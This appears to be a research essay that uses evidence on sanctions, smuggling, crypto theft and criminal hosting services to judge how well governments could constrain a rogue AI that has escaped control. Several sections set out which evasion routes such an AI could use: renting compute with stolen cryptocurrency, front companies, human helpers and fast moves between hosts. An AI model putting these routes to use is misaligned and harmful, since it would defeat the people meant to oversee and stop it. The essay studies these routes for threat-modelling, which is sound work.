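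Early studied 96 cases of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002, using the Hufbauer data on outcomes and his own measures of outside support. He counts a country as a trade-based sanctions buster if its trade with the target rises dramatically after the sanctions begin. In a short Cato Unbound essay, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, he reports that having even one such partner in a given year can make US sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed that year, and makes the US government 7 per cent more likely to give up. The 30 per cent appears to be a relative change, so one sanctions buster would cut a 10 per cent chance of success to 7 per cent.

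Foreign aid also affects whether sanctions succeed. When a target's annual aid rises by about $230 million (one standard deviation), sanctions become about 9 per cent less likely to succeed in that year and 41 per cent more likely to end in failure. A fall of similar size makes success 9 per cent more likely and failure 30 per cent less likely. Leaders can use extra aid to compensate supporters hurt by the sanctions, but a leader who comes to depend on aid is vulnerable if the donor stops paying.

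The two kinds of help usually have different motives. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early 2009), an earlier study of 77 cases from 1950 to 1990, found much stronger support for a commercial explanation of sanctions-busting trade than for a political one. It also found that the sender's close allies were more likely than other states to bust its sanctions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, was a trading hub for Iran for decades, and its sanctions-busting trade accelerated after it formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. Merchants in Dubai wanted the profits, and the alliance gave them political cover.

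Aid-based sanctions busters are much rarer, because aid costs the donor money. A government normally becomes one only when it has a strong political motive, funds to spare, and no profitable way to help through trade. The Soviet Union's support for Cuba fits this pattern.

Without a sympathetic government, a rogue AI would probably receive nothing like Soviet aid to Cuba. Private donors might be a rough substitute, but they could also withdraw. The AI could still find sellers and landlords who wanted its money, and helpers of this kind are more common than patrons.

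Early's 30 per cent does not apply to a rogue AI, though, because he measures the trade of whole countries. Iran offered Dubai's merchants a large market next door, and their government had good reasons to protect them. A single AI might bring in too little business for any government to defend the firms that dealt with it, especially if other governments regarded it as a danger to everyone. But a firm that supplies a rogue AI might think it is serving an ordinary customer, and would then need no special incentive or government protection.

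Recent trade data suggest that states can still get plenty of commercial help. Yalcin and colleagues find that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew more than the usual diversion of trade would explain, and infer that trading with those countries became cheaper. They think the gains might outweigh Russia's losses from the sanctions, but warn readers to treat the estimates cautiously.

### Armed and terrorist groups

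The closest cases to a rogue AI in these data are UN sanctions meant to constrain armed and terrorist groups. The targets are not states, and the Security Council often cares less about persuading them than about depriving them of money and weapons. Biersteker and van Bergeijk extend their advice about al-Qaeda, to aim for constraint, to most other armed groups that are not governments. (Sanctions and police action against individual criminals raise somewhat different problems.)

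The 27 per cent figure combines constraint with signalling and covers government officials as well as rebels, so it cannot be taken as the success rate for such groups. A separate rate for armed groups would be based on only some of the 63 episodes, and a rate for terrorist groups on even fewer.

Researchers also know little about which measures produced the successes. The UN sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State combine an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime* (Wachtel, 2024) urges the committee in charge to work out which of the three are most and least effective, which suggests that it had not done so more than 20 years after the September 2001 attacks. The answer would matter a great deal for a rogue AI, since an asset freeze could hit its accounts but a travel ban would not affect it. A ban on selling it accelerators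 would bear some resemblance to an arms embargo, but ordinary companies buy accelerators by the thousand and don't buy weapons that way.

The bigger databases can't fill this gap. The Global Sanctions Data Base has 159 cases in which the sender wanted to stop terrorism, but they are listed under the countries concerned. According to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, targets are less likely to comply when terrorism is the issue, which is again a result about coercion. Djankov and Su say that sanctions against terrorism have a significant deterrent effect, but their regressions don't seem to support this. Across all senders, they find no statistically significant link between these sanctions and deaths from terrorism. US sanctions are significantly linked to more deaths, but that may only be because the United States imposes sanctions where terrorism is already bad.

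Armed groups also have a physical presence that a rogue AI might lack. Many hold territory, and all of them have to feed fighters and move weapons, which gives soldiers and border guards something to intercept. Sanctions against them usually coincide with other pressures, often peacekeeping, mediation or the use of force. If a rebel army shrinks, researchers have to decide how much of the decline came from the asset freeze and how much from the fighting. Because these groups depend on people and supply lines, evidence from them could overstate how well an AI on rented machines can be constrained. But an AI that needed thousands of scarce accelerators might be easier to constrain than a militia that can fight with old rifles.

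The purpose of sanctions differs too. The Security Council can reasonably be satisfied if an armed group has to pay more for its weapons and launches fewer attacks. Governments facing a rogue AI would need to know how much hardware it would have to lose to stop being dangerous. If one surviving copy could rebuild the rest, an outcome that counts as effective constraint in the UN data might not be enough.

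## How North Korea, Iran and Russia get banned technology, and what depends on being a state

North Korea, Iran and Russia get around sanctions in many ways, only some of which depend on being a state. Moving cargo across a friendly border requires territory, for example, but breaking into a cryptocurrency exchange requires little more than skill and an internet connection. A rogue AI without a state to shelter it could not copy the methods that depend on statehood, so the smuggling argument has to rest on the others.

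| Method | What it depends on | Open to a rogue AI without a sheltering state? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection at the UN Security Council | A patron with a veto | No |
| Shipping goods over a friendly border | Territory | No, though it could rent machines abroad |
| Sending workers abroad and keeping their pay | Power over citizens and their families | No, though it could do some of the work itself |
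| Carrying valuables under diplomatic immunity | Embassies | No |
| Moving money through a central bank | Foreign reserves and accounts | No |
| Buying through a front company | A registered name and a bank account | Yes, with human help |
| Doing remote work under a false identity | An internet connection and local helpers | Yes |
| Stealing cryptocurrency | An internet connection and skill | Yes |

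### What only a state can use

The UN Security Council has had sanctions on North Korea since 2006, and a Panel of Experts used to investigate violations and report on them twice a year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which ran out on 30 April. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China and Russia have also blocked attempts at a Council response to recent missile launches.

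The veto left the sanctions in force but ended the Council's panel of investigators. In October 2024, eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement. In its first report, the team complained that the panel's end had left no effective international body to monitor violations. Some Council members appear to think the team has less authority than a body the Council appoints.

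North Korea sent Russia arms and troops and received fuel and weapons, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. This trade does not prove that Russia cast its veto in return for North Korea's help, but it does show that a patron can supply fuel and weapons as well as votes. By July 2026 the two countries were also close to finishing their first road bridge, over the Tumen River, which will let goods cross between them without passing through a third country's customs.

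A Security Council veto would help a rogue AI less than it helps North Korea, because officials who find the AI's machines in their own country can seize them under national law without asking the Council. A patron state would help the AI mainly by letting it run on the patron's territory.

North Korea also raises money by sending its citizens abroad to work. The Security Council banned this in 2017 and told governments to send the workers home by the end of 2019. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, which accompanied the team's September 2026 report, estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 workers are still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. They brought in between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

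The North Korean state takes 80 to 90 per cent of what its workers abroad earn, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Up to 100,000 North Korean workers sent abroad*, and some workers fall into debt to the state because it takes more than they make. The authorities restrict their movements, and those who defect risk reprisals against relatives at home. Russia helps disguise some of the workers by giving them student visas. Unlike a private smuggler, North Korea can also invoke treaties in its defence. When the monitoring team published its findings, the North Korean foreign ministry replied that the country was exercising "legitimate rights" under its treaties, as The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026).

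A rogue AI has no citizens whose wages it could take, so it would have to pay its helpers, deceive them or win them over. It might also try blackmail, but a blackmailed helper can go to the police, which a North Korean labourer in Russia cannot realistically do. However, the AI would need far fewer people, because copies of the model could do most work that requires only a computer. A lack of helpers would matter for physical jobs, such as installing servers or signing for a delivery.

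Embassies and central banks also help sanctioned states move gold and cash. In March 2015 customs officers at Dhaka airport found nearly 27 kilograms of gold, worth about $1.4 million, in the luggage of a North Korean diplomat. Because he had diplomatic immunity, Bangladesh sent him home instead of prosecuting him. In May 2018 the US Treasury accused Iran's central bank of helping a currency network in the United Arab Emirates that had turned money from Iranian accounts abroad into hundreds of millions of dollars in banknotes for the overseas arm of the Revolutionary Guards. Anyone carrying gold for a rogue AI would have no such immunity, and the AI would have no national reserves.

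### What a company name or an internet connection can do

Russian buyers often need only an ordinary company in a third country to get banned technology. According to US prosecutors, Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, and others ran shell companies there that bought American micro-displays, tiny screens used in rifle scopes and night-vision goggles. They hid from the manufacturer that the real customers were in Russia. Between May 2022 and August 2023, the companies sent more than $1.6 million to the United States for these purchases. Marchenko pleaded guilty in February 2024 and was later sentenced to three years in prison.

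The buyers needed the Russian state only once the screens reached Russia, where customs officers had no reason to stop them. A rogue AI could handle the correspondence, and if it rented computing power it would have nothing to ship. But a company and its bank account generally need a person behind them, and that person can go to prison. The front-company method lasts longest where the local government leaves the helpers alone, as Dubai did for decades with merchants who traded with Iran.

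North Korea's remote IT workers take jobs with foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay home. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, reports that North Korea based teams of these workers in at least eight countries between January 2024 and September 2025, including 1,000 to 1,500 people in China.

The workers also relied on helpers in Japan, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, helped North Koreans hold remote jobs at more than 300 US companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department has a continuing campaign against people in the United States who provide this kind of help.

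Remote work is probably the method an AI could copy most easily, since an AI needs no visa or sleep. But Chapman's part in the scheme suggests that even a worker who can do the whole job over the internet may need someone in the employer's country, and that person is much easier to arrest than a programmer in China.

North Korea earns far more from theft than from labour abroad. The FBI (2025) blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on or about 21 February 2025. The monitoring team values that theft at $1.4 billion, and attributes at least $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). This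 is at least two and a half times what the labourers abroad brought in that year.

A single theft in 2026 was larger than all of this. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October, and the FBI blamed North Korea two days later (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026). As of 30 October, the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs counted $7.4 billion in North Korean thefts in 2026 and $12.8 billion since 2017 (*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*).

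North Korea denies the Binance theft. President Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", as Yeni Şafak reported in *FBI* (2026). However, two analysis firms, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had each pointed to the same North Korean group within a day of the attack, before the FBI did.

Binance accounts for about 86 per cent of the 2026 total. In the first half of the year North Korean hackers took only about $643 million, most of it in two attacks, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). An AI that funded itself by theft might have a similarly uneven income. One success could pay for years of computing, but there could also be long periods when it stole very little.

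The theft itself requires only an internet connection, but the North Korean state supports it heavily. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that nearly all of the country's hackers and IT workers answer to government, military or party bodies under UN sanctions. One university has long sent talented graduates to the hacking units. The state trains and pays these people, and foreign police cannot arrest them inside the country.

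A sufficiently capable AI would not need the training or the salaries, but it would still need somewhere safe to run. If investigators traced an attack to a rented machine, they could ask the machine's owner to switch it off. They could not stop a hacker in Pyongyang this way. The AI might not gain much from its speed at this stage, since most of the Binance money left within about 20 minutes.

### From stolen money to goods

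The smuggling argument assumes that having cryptocurrency is practically as good as having the things it could buy. North Korea's experience only partly supports this, because software can handle the first stage the money goes through after a theft, but the next stage still needs people.

In the software stage, the thieves move the money among many accounts to hide where it came from. The analysis firm Elliptic counted more than 20,000 digital wallets and at least 65,000 transactions in the week after the Binance theft, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers made memecoins to launder stolen crypto*. That is about one every ten seconds, and much of the work was automated. A rogue AI could presumably do this at least as well as North Korea does.

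The thieves need other people to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (Reuters, 26 November 2026), Howcroft reports Elliptic's view that the launderers would still need something like an over-the-counter broker, a dealer who trades directly with customers, to get cash. TRM Labs' head of policy told her that the laundering could take months or even years.

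Many of these brokers work in China. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea relied heavily on them to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash, and that at least fifteen Chinese banks had handled money from the thefts or from IT work. In 2024, some of the team's member governments gave China most of their information about this, including names. Brokers face much less risk if local police are unlikely to act on such information.

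North Korea needs the brokers because most people who sell it fuel, machinery or weapons parts want ordinary money. But it can make some purchases without them. The monitoring team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins (cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency such as the dollar) directly in deals for military equipment and for copper, which goes into munitions.

A strong point in favour of the smuggling argument is that a rogue AI could rent computing without a broker, a bank or a border crossing if the seller accepts digital payment, and the sums could be small by North Korean standards. One per cent of what left Binance is $63 million, which would rent about 2,400 accelerators for a year at an assumed price of $3 an hour each.

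But someone would still have to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because the seller has to pay for electricity, staff and loans. The seller would now bear the risk of doing so. After the Binance theft, the FBI published 628 addresses that it linked to the stolen money and urged cryptocurrency businesses to block transactions with them. A computing company that wants to keep its own accounts open has good reason to refuse such money. A company that does not care where the money came from is in effect doing the broker's job, and would probably charge for it.

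An AI that rents its machines also has to pay for them every month or every hour, whereas Marchenko's customers needed each batch of screens only once. Each payment gives an investigator or a nervous supplier another chance to notice something. The AI could also have plenty of money but be unable to spend it before it is frozen or seized. Issuers and governments had frozen, seized or returned more than $2.9 billion of the Binance money by 23 November, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

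Whether a rogue AI would need human brokers depends on how much computing it could rent from sellers who take digital payment and do few checks on their customers. If it could rent enough for its purposes, it would be in a better position than North Korea. Otherwise, it would need people to convert its money into a form that larger sellers accept, and those people would have to live somewhere that tolerates them.

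### What taxes and territory allow

A weapons programme earns almost nothing, and sanctions raise the price of much of what it buys. A state can cover that loss for decades because it can tax people, take their wages or cut other spending. North Korea has been under Security Council sanctions for 20 years, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated in April 2026 that it had "a few dozen" nuclear warheads. Iran and Russia can also pay for imports by selling oil.

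A rogue AI that rents its machines can't stockpile computing the way a government stockpiles spare parts before sanctions tighten. It could save money in good months, but if it misses a payment, the provider can close the account, and the AI will own no hardware despite months of earlier payments. A willing private host who owned the machines would solve part of this problem, since the AI would then mainly need electricity and repairs, but police could find the address where the machines were kept.

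Stockpiles give a state time to find new suppliers. A government with two years' worth of a component can lose its best smuggling route and wait until another opens. With more time and money it can also try to make its own chips, although none of the three countries can yet make anything close to a leading AI accelerator. An AI running on a few weeks of prepaid computing would have to find a new supplier almost at once. It might manage this, because it can search and negotiate quickly, but it would have time for far fewer failed attempts.

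Territory also lets a state build a large facility and guard it openly. On 4 June 2026 North Korea showed off a new plant for making nuclear weapons material, which South Korean authorities judged to be for enriching uranium. Foreign governments can study such a plant in satellite images, but they can't close it without an attack or a deal. Soldiers, air defences and the risk of war protect it much better than secrecy would.

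Like an enrichment plant, a large group of accelerators uses a lot of electricity and needs a building, cooling and regular deliveries. A rogue AI without a state to shelter it would have to keep all of that secret or split it among many sites. METR found that agents inside AI companies could not hide a large unauthorised deployment, which also suggests that secrecy would be difficult. North Korea can keep its largest sites running even if everyone knows where they are, but a rogue AI on ordinary commercial machines could lose a site the same day it was discovered.

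Many small sites can each run a copy of a model, but work that needs thousands of accelerators to exchange data constantly, such as training a large new model, is much harder when the accelerators are spread across such sites and linked by ordinary internet connections. A state's record of building large, fixed installations under sanctions is therefore a poor guide to what a rogue AI could build, though it may be a better guide to what a state sheltering the AI could build for it.

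### Why the record is unrepresentative

North Korea, Iran and Russia are the standard examples of sanctions evasion because they have held out against sanctions. Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, is cited much less often. Focusing on the states that held out makes evasion look easier than it is for a typical target. Those states have also had a lot of practice. North Korea has spent two decades building up front companies, brokers and friendly officials, and a newly escaped AI would start with none of them.

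Investigators can also report only the cases they detect. The monitoring team counts thefts only when it can attribute them to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, so its totals are minimums. Chainalysis noted that North Korea stole a record amount in 2025 with 74 per cent fewer known attacks, and thought this might mean that outsiders see "only the most visible portion" of the activity (quoted in PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025*, 2026).

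Failed attempts are even harder to count. When a supplier turns down a suspicious order, there is usually no prosecution and no public record. Researchers know about some successful purchases and some that ended in arrest, but they don't know how many other attempts failed, so they can't work out how often evasion succeeds. Because the known cases leave out both successes and refusals, nobody knows whether they make evasion look harder or easier than it is.

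The available figures are often rough. In the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the highest estimate of the number of labourers abroad is nearly three times the lowest. The report relies on public sources and on information from the team's member governments, all of which want the sanctions enforced. The team says it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but it expresses high confidence in its findings. It also notified 35 countries before publication and printed substantive replies.

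The biggest problem with using cases like Marchenko's to make forecasts about AI is the type of goods smuggled. These are mostly components that fit in a parcel, and a missile or a rifle scope needs only a handful. At a rough price of $30,000 each, the $1.6 million that his network spent over 15 months would buy about 50 data-centre accelerators, with nothing left for servers or electricity. Smugglers have also moved AI chips, and evidence about those shipments is more relevant than evidence about micro-displays.

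The small-parcel cases suggest that export controls alone would not stop a rogue AI that could do serious harm with 50 accelerators. They are little evidence of whether a rogue AI that needed tens of thousands could get them. A closer comparison for that is the large installations that sanctioned states have managed to build only on territory they control.

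## Action against criminal services and groups that hold no territory

Cryptocurrency exchanges that serve criminals, hosting companies that ignore the police and networks of hijacked computers resemble a rogue AI more closely than North Korea, Iran or Russia does. They rent or hijack servers, deal with customers online, and can move to new machines under a new company name when someone shuts them down. A useful measure of how well action against them works is the comeback time, which runs from a shutdown or sanctions designation to the return of the same service.

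The evidence on criminal services is better than the evidence on smugglers. Official notices name the people and companies involved, though they give only the government's side, and court records add detail that a defendant can contest. Outsiders can check what happened afterward because routing records show which network carries a block of internet addresses and public blockchains show payments. Most of this checking is done by companies that sell protection against these services. They have little reason to report on a service that never came back, so published recovery times probably overstate how often services recover.

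### Five services and their comeback times

| Service | Action | Comeback time | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, a botnet | Police seized its servers, January 2021 | Nearly ten months | Again among the most common malware within a year |
| Hydra, a drug market | Police seized its servers and money, April 2022 | Never returned | Rivals took over the trade |
| Garantex, an exchange | Governments seized its domains and froze funds, March 2025 | Weeks, as Grinex | Customer balances, then billions of dollars in trade |
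| Lumma, a password stealer | Microsoft and governments seized its domains, May 2025 | Weeks | Close to its usual level by July |
| Aeza, a hosting firm | Designation, July 2025 | Began moving within a day | Still operating in December 2025 |

On 5 April 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Hydra, the largest Russian-language drug market on the dark web, and Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange. German police had just seized Hydra's servers, along with bitcoin worth about €23 million, and the market never came back. Nobody seized Garantex's servers that year, and the exchange handled more than $14.5 billion of cryptocurrency in 2024, according to Global Ledger's *Same Garantex, Different Sauce. New Russian Exchange Grinex Launched*.

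This comparison suggests that seizing a service's machines does more damage than forbidding people to deal with it, although an exchange and a drug market differ in other ways. Hydra's customers also found other places to trade. BlackSprut, one of the markets that grew after Hydra closed, handled $1.85 billion in transactions between January and September 2025, according to *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025).

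In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the web domains of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex and froze more than $26 million, and American prosecutors charged two executives. Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since 2019, according to Willkie's *DOJ announces the seizure of domains associated with cryptocurrency exchange Garantex* (2025). Within weeks, customers' balances were appearing at Grinex, a new exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan.

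Global Ledger counted deposits at Grinex of 41.7 million USDT, a stablecoin worth about a dollar. That is roughly what Garantex handled in an average day in 2024. The count covers only the new exchange's early period. When the Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, it said billions of dollars had already passed through the exchange.

Grinex kept operating after that designation too. It announced a full suspension on 16 April 2026, after a theft of about $13.7 million, according to ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026). The exchange blamed the agencies of "hostile states" in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *$13.74M Hack Shuts Down Sanctioned Grinex* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia-Linked Crypto Exchange Grinex Says Lost Over $13Mln in Cyberattack* (2026) notes that it offered no evidence, and the analysis firm Chainalysis doubted the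 claim because the stolen money did not move as it usually does in state operations.

The loss equals about eight hours of Garantex's average trading volume in 2024. Most of an exchange's turnover belongs to its customers, so a business that moves billions may have little money of its own to cover a loss. Similarly, a rogue AI could handle large sums and still be unable to pay for its machines after one week of heavy losses.

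Emotet was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its operators controlled from central servers and rented to other criminals. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over those servers. They then used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a file, which deleted Emotet from them in April. In November another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new copies of Emotet. In January 2022 the security company Check Point again ranked Emotet as the most common malware.

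Police could clean the infected machines because they all took instructions from the same servers. If each copy of an AI held the full model weights, the copies would not need a central server, so seizing one machine might give investigators no control over the rest.

Lumma, a program for stealing passwords that criminals rented by subscription, came back much faster than Emotet did. In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web domains, but attacks were close to their usual level by July, according to the security company Trend Micro. Lumma declined more in the autumn, after someone published what they claimed were personal details of its leading members and many customers moved to rival products.

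### How Aeza stayed online

Aeza, a company in St Petersburg, sold "bulletproof" hosting, meaning servers whose operator ignores complaints and legal demands. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* accuses it of serving ransomware groups, the darknet drug market BlackSprut and the operators of Lumma, a data-stealing program. On 1 July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Aeza, four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British front company. The resulting asset freeze also covered any firm in which they together owned at least half.

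Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* reports that a Serbian company was registered only hours after the announcement, and that Aeza began transferring its American internet addresses to it within 24 hours. A British company called Hypercore, with infrastructure directly linked to Aeza, appeared on 3 July. Silent Push, another security company, saw blocks of Aeza's addresses start moving to Hypercore's network on 20 July and counted more than 2,100 addresses there.

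The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, along with Aeza's new director, another employee and front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan (The Record, *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*). Aeza began moving within a day, but the two governments took 141 days to list the companies it moved to. They may have spent some of that time gathering evidence that would survive a legal challenge. A rogue AI could exploit the same delay if it could find new hosts and helpers as quickly as Aeza set up companies.

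The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) quotes a senior British officer who predicted that such sanctions would "inhibit" criminals' ability to carry out their schemes. Aeza was still operating on 4 December, according to Vejnbender, but two weeks is too short to test that prediction. Nobody has published figures for the customers or income Aeza lost, and routing records can't show them. The sanctions may have made its business less profitable without taking it offline.

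Aeza also stayed online because some of its suppliers kept serving it. About half of its address blocks reached the rest of the internet through one German company, aurologic, which replaced a British provider that had dropped Aeza in 2024. Aurologic's chief executive said Aeza Group was not a contractual customer of his company, which he said followed German law. The European Union had not sanctioned Aeza, so the American and British listings did not oblige aurologic to disconnect it under European law.

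Recorded Future found a clearer weak point at another high-risk host, Global-Data System IT Corporation, which routed all eleven of its active address blocks through aurologic, so that one company could have seriously disrupted its service. For a rogue AI, the equivalent would be a cloud company or network operator that many of its machines depended on. Aeza's quick recovery therefore partly reflects how little European law required of its suppliers, and a more determined coalition might have slowed it down.

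Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes how another web host, Stark Industries, pre-empted EU sanctions. Recorded Future (2025) concluded that regional sanctions alone are insufficient against a host of that size.

### Tornado Cash and the law on ownerless code

The Treasury could designate Aeza because it had owners and directors. Tornado Cash raised the question of whether sanctions can reach code that nobody owns. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the link between the sender and recipient of cryptocurrency by pooling many people's deposits. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the Ethereum blockchain, manage the pools. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change or delete the main pool contracts, so neither they nor anyone else could switch them off.

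The Treasury designated Tornado Cash in August 2022 and accused it of helping to launder more than $7 billion, some of it stolen by North Korea. The Treasury issued a fuller designation that November. Six users sued, and the American exchange Coinbase funded their case. A district court sided with the Treasury in 2023, reasoning that the founders, developers and holders of a voting token together formed an organisation with an interest in the contracts.

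The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions, allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody could do that with the immutable contracts, so they were not property and the Treasury could not block them.

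The Treasury had also argued that the contracts were property because its rules define property to include contracts and services. The judges answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that the code was a tool for providing a service, not a service itself. They noted that the sanctions did not stop North Koreans from using the pools, and said Congress would have to fill any gap in the statute.

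The ruling did not cover contracts that someone could still alter, and the judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could designate. The Treasury removed it from the sanctions list in March 2025. The law was much easier to apply to the people who built Tornado Cash than to its code. One founder, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list. In August 2025 a jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

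A rogue AI would fit the statute badly for a different reason. American sanctions rules let officials designate a "person", meaning an individual or an entity, and define an entity as a partnership, corporation, group or other organisation. An AI is not an individual. A court might accept that an AI and its human helpers form a group, but it would be harder to argue that a program acting alone is an organisation.

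The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about property would probably be less of an obstacle. Model weights sit on machines whose owners can delete them or lock other people out, so somebody can control each copy. But the most likely owner of the weights is the developer that lost control of them. If that developer is an American company, the statute would not cover the weights unless a foreign party also had an interest in them.

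The same problem arises with money. An AI that is not a legal person can't own a cryptocurrency wallet, so officials would have to show that a foreign host, helper or theft victim had an interest in its contents. Forfeiture may be easier if the money is stolen, because American prosecutors can bring a civil case against the property itself without first establishing who owns it.

Listing the people and companies around the AI would avoid most of these difficulties. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* announces sanctions on a virtual private network provider and its administrator for selling services to ransomware groups. Officials could similarly list a foreign host or supplier that knowingly served a rogue AI. They would gain nothing by listing a reputable cloud company that didn't know who its customer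 was, since it would probably close the account if they asked. A list of cryptocurrency wallets would soon go out of date.

American companies made Tornado Cash harder to use after the designation, even though they could not stop the contracts. The software site GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code, Circle froze stablecoins at the listed addresses, and companies that connect apps to Ethereum blocked requests to the service. A person with enough technical skill could still use the pools, and a capable AI presumably could too.

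A rogue AI differs from Tornado Cash in the computing it needs. Thousands of machines around the world run every Ethereum contract, so Tornado Cash does not have to rent servers from anyone. A blockchain provides far too little computing power to run a large AI model, so the AI needs particular machines, and a court can order the owner of each one to turn it off.

### Freezing stablecoins

Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, kept the kind of control that Tornado Cash's developers gave up. Each can freeze the tokens at an address by adding that address to a blocklist in the token's contract. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to the authorities or to a victim.

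Issuers can freeze money at the request of the police, without a designation. The Fifth Circuit's ruling would therefore not stop them from freezing a rogue AI's money, even if the law had no category for the AI. They would need good evidence that the address belonged to the AI, because a mistake would cut off an innocent business.

Tether helped to close the exchange Garantex by freezing wallets that held about $28 million shortly before its website was seized. After the later Binance theft, $2.9 billion was frozen or recovered, about 46 per cent of what the thieves took. That total includes court seizures and voluntary returns as well as stablecoin freezes, so it overstates what issuers can do alone.

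Stablecoin issuers have to freeze funds before the holders convert them to other assets. Roy reports in *Sanctioned crypto exchange Grinex suspends trading after $14M hack* that about $15 million in USDT left the affected wallets after the Grinex theft, and that the thieves converted it to avoid a freeze. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to freeze them, but an exchange can freeze coins it holds for a customer.

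Grinex also worked with a rouble-backed stablecoin whose issuer had little reason to help American investigators. The coin suited the exchange because its customers mostly wanted roubles. A company that rents out accelerators usually wants dollars or something it can quickly turn into dollars, so a rogue AI paying such a company would have less freedom than Grinex to choose a currency beyond Western control.

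### Sanctions on organised crime

Governments have sanctioned drug traffickers and smugglers for three decades, so there is some evidence about how designation affects people who have money but no state. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with officials, UN investigators, lawyers and others. It does not assess whether these sanctions work overall, and many of its examples of success come from officials who worked on sanctions and might give them too much credit.

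Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo's best example of coercion is Colombia's Cali cartel. American sanctions on Colombian traffickers began in 1995, and key figures in the cartel and members of their families eventually gave up crime almost entirely. In 2014 the United States removed 308 people and businesses linked to the cartel from its sanctions list. Sanctions were only part of the pressure, which also included indictments, rewards for information and help for Colombia's courts and police. In Mexico, by contrast, they find few signs that two decades of heavy sanctions have reduced the threat from drug trafficking.

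The Cali traffickers had a reason to settle because listed criminals want to use their money, open bank accounts and travel, and a government can offer to let them do so if they change. In Guinea-Bissau, listed politicians and officers particularly missed travelling abroad for holidays and medical treatment. An AI that wanted money only to keep itself running would gain nothing from being allowed to travel or retire comfortably. Success in coercing traffickers is therefore weak evidence that anyone could coerce an AI.

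Criminals also respond to sanctions by changing their business. One Libyan sanctioned by the UN in 2018 stopped smuggling people and reportedly moved into drugs, which paid better and attracted less international attention. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo would count such a shift as a partial success if the new activity does less harm. That standard is harder to apply to a rogue AI. If sanctions pushed it from theft into honest freelance work, its victims would benefit, but it would still have money for computing.

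The findings about helpers apply better to a rogue AI. Former US officials told Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo that sanctions in Mexico were most likely to affect people further down the chain than the famous cartel leaders. A former ambassador singled out third- or fourth-level money launderers who lived in nice houses and were only a little complicit. A rogue AI's human suppliers might often be people like this, with no great loyalty to it.

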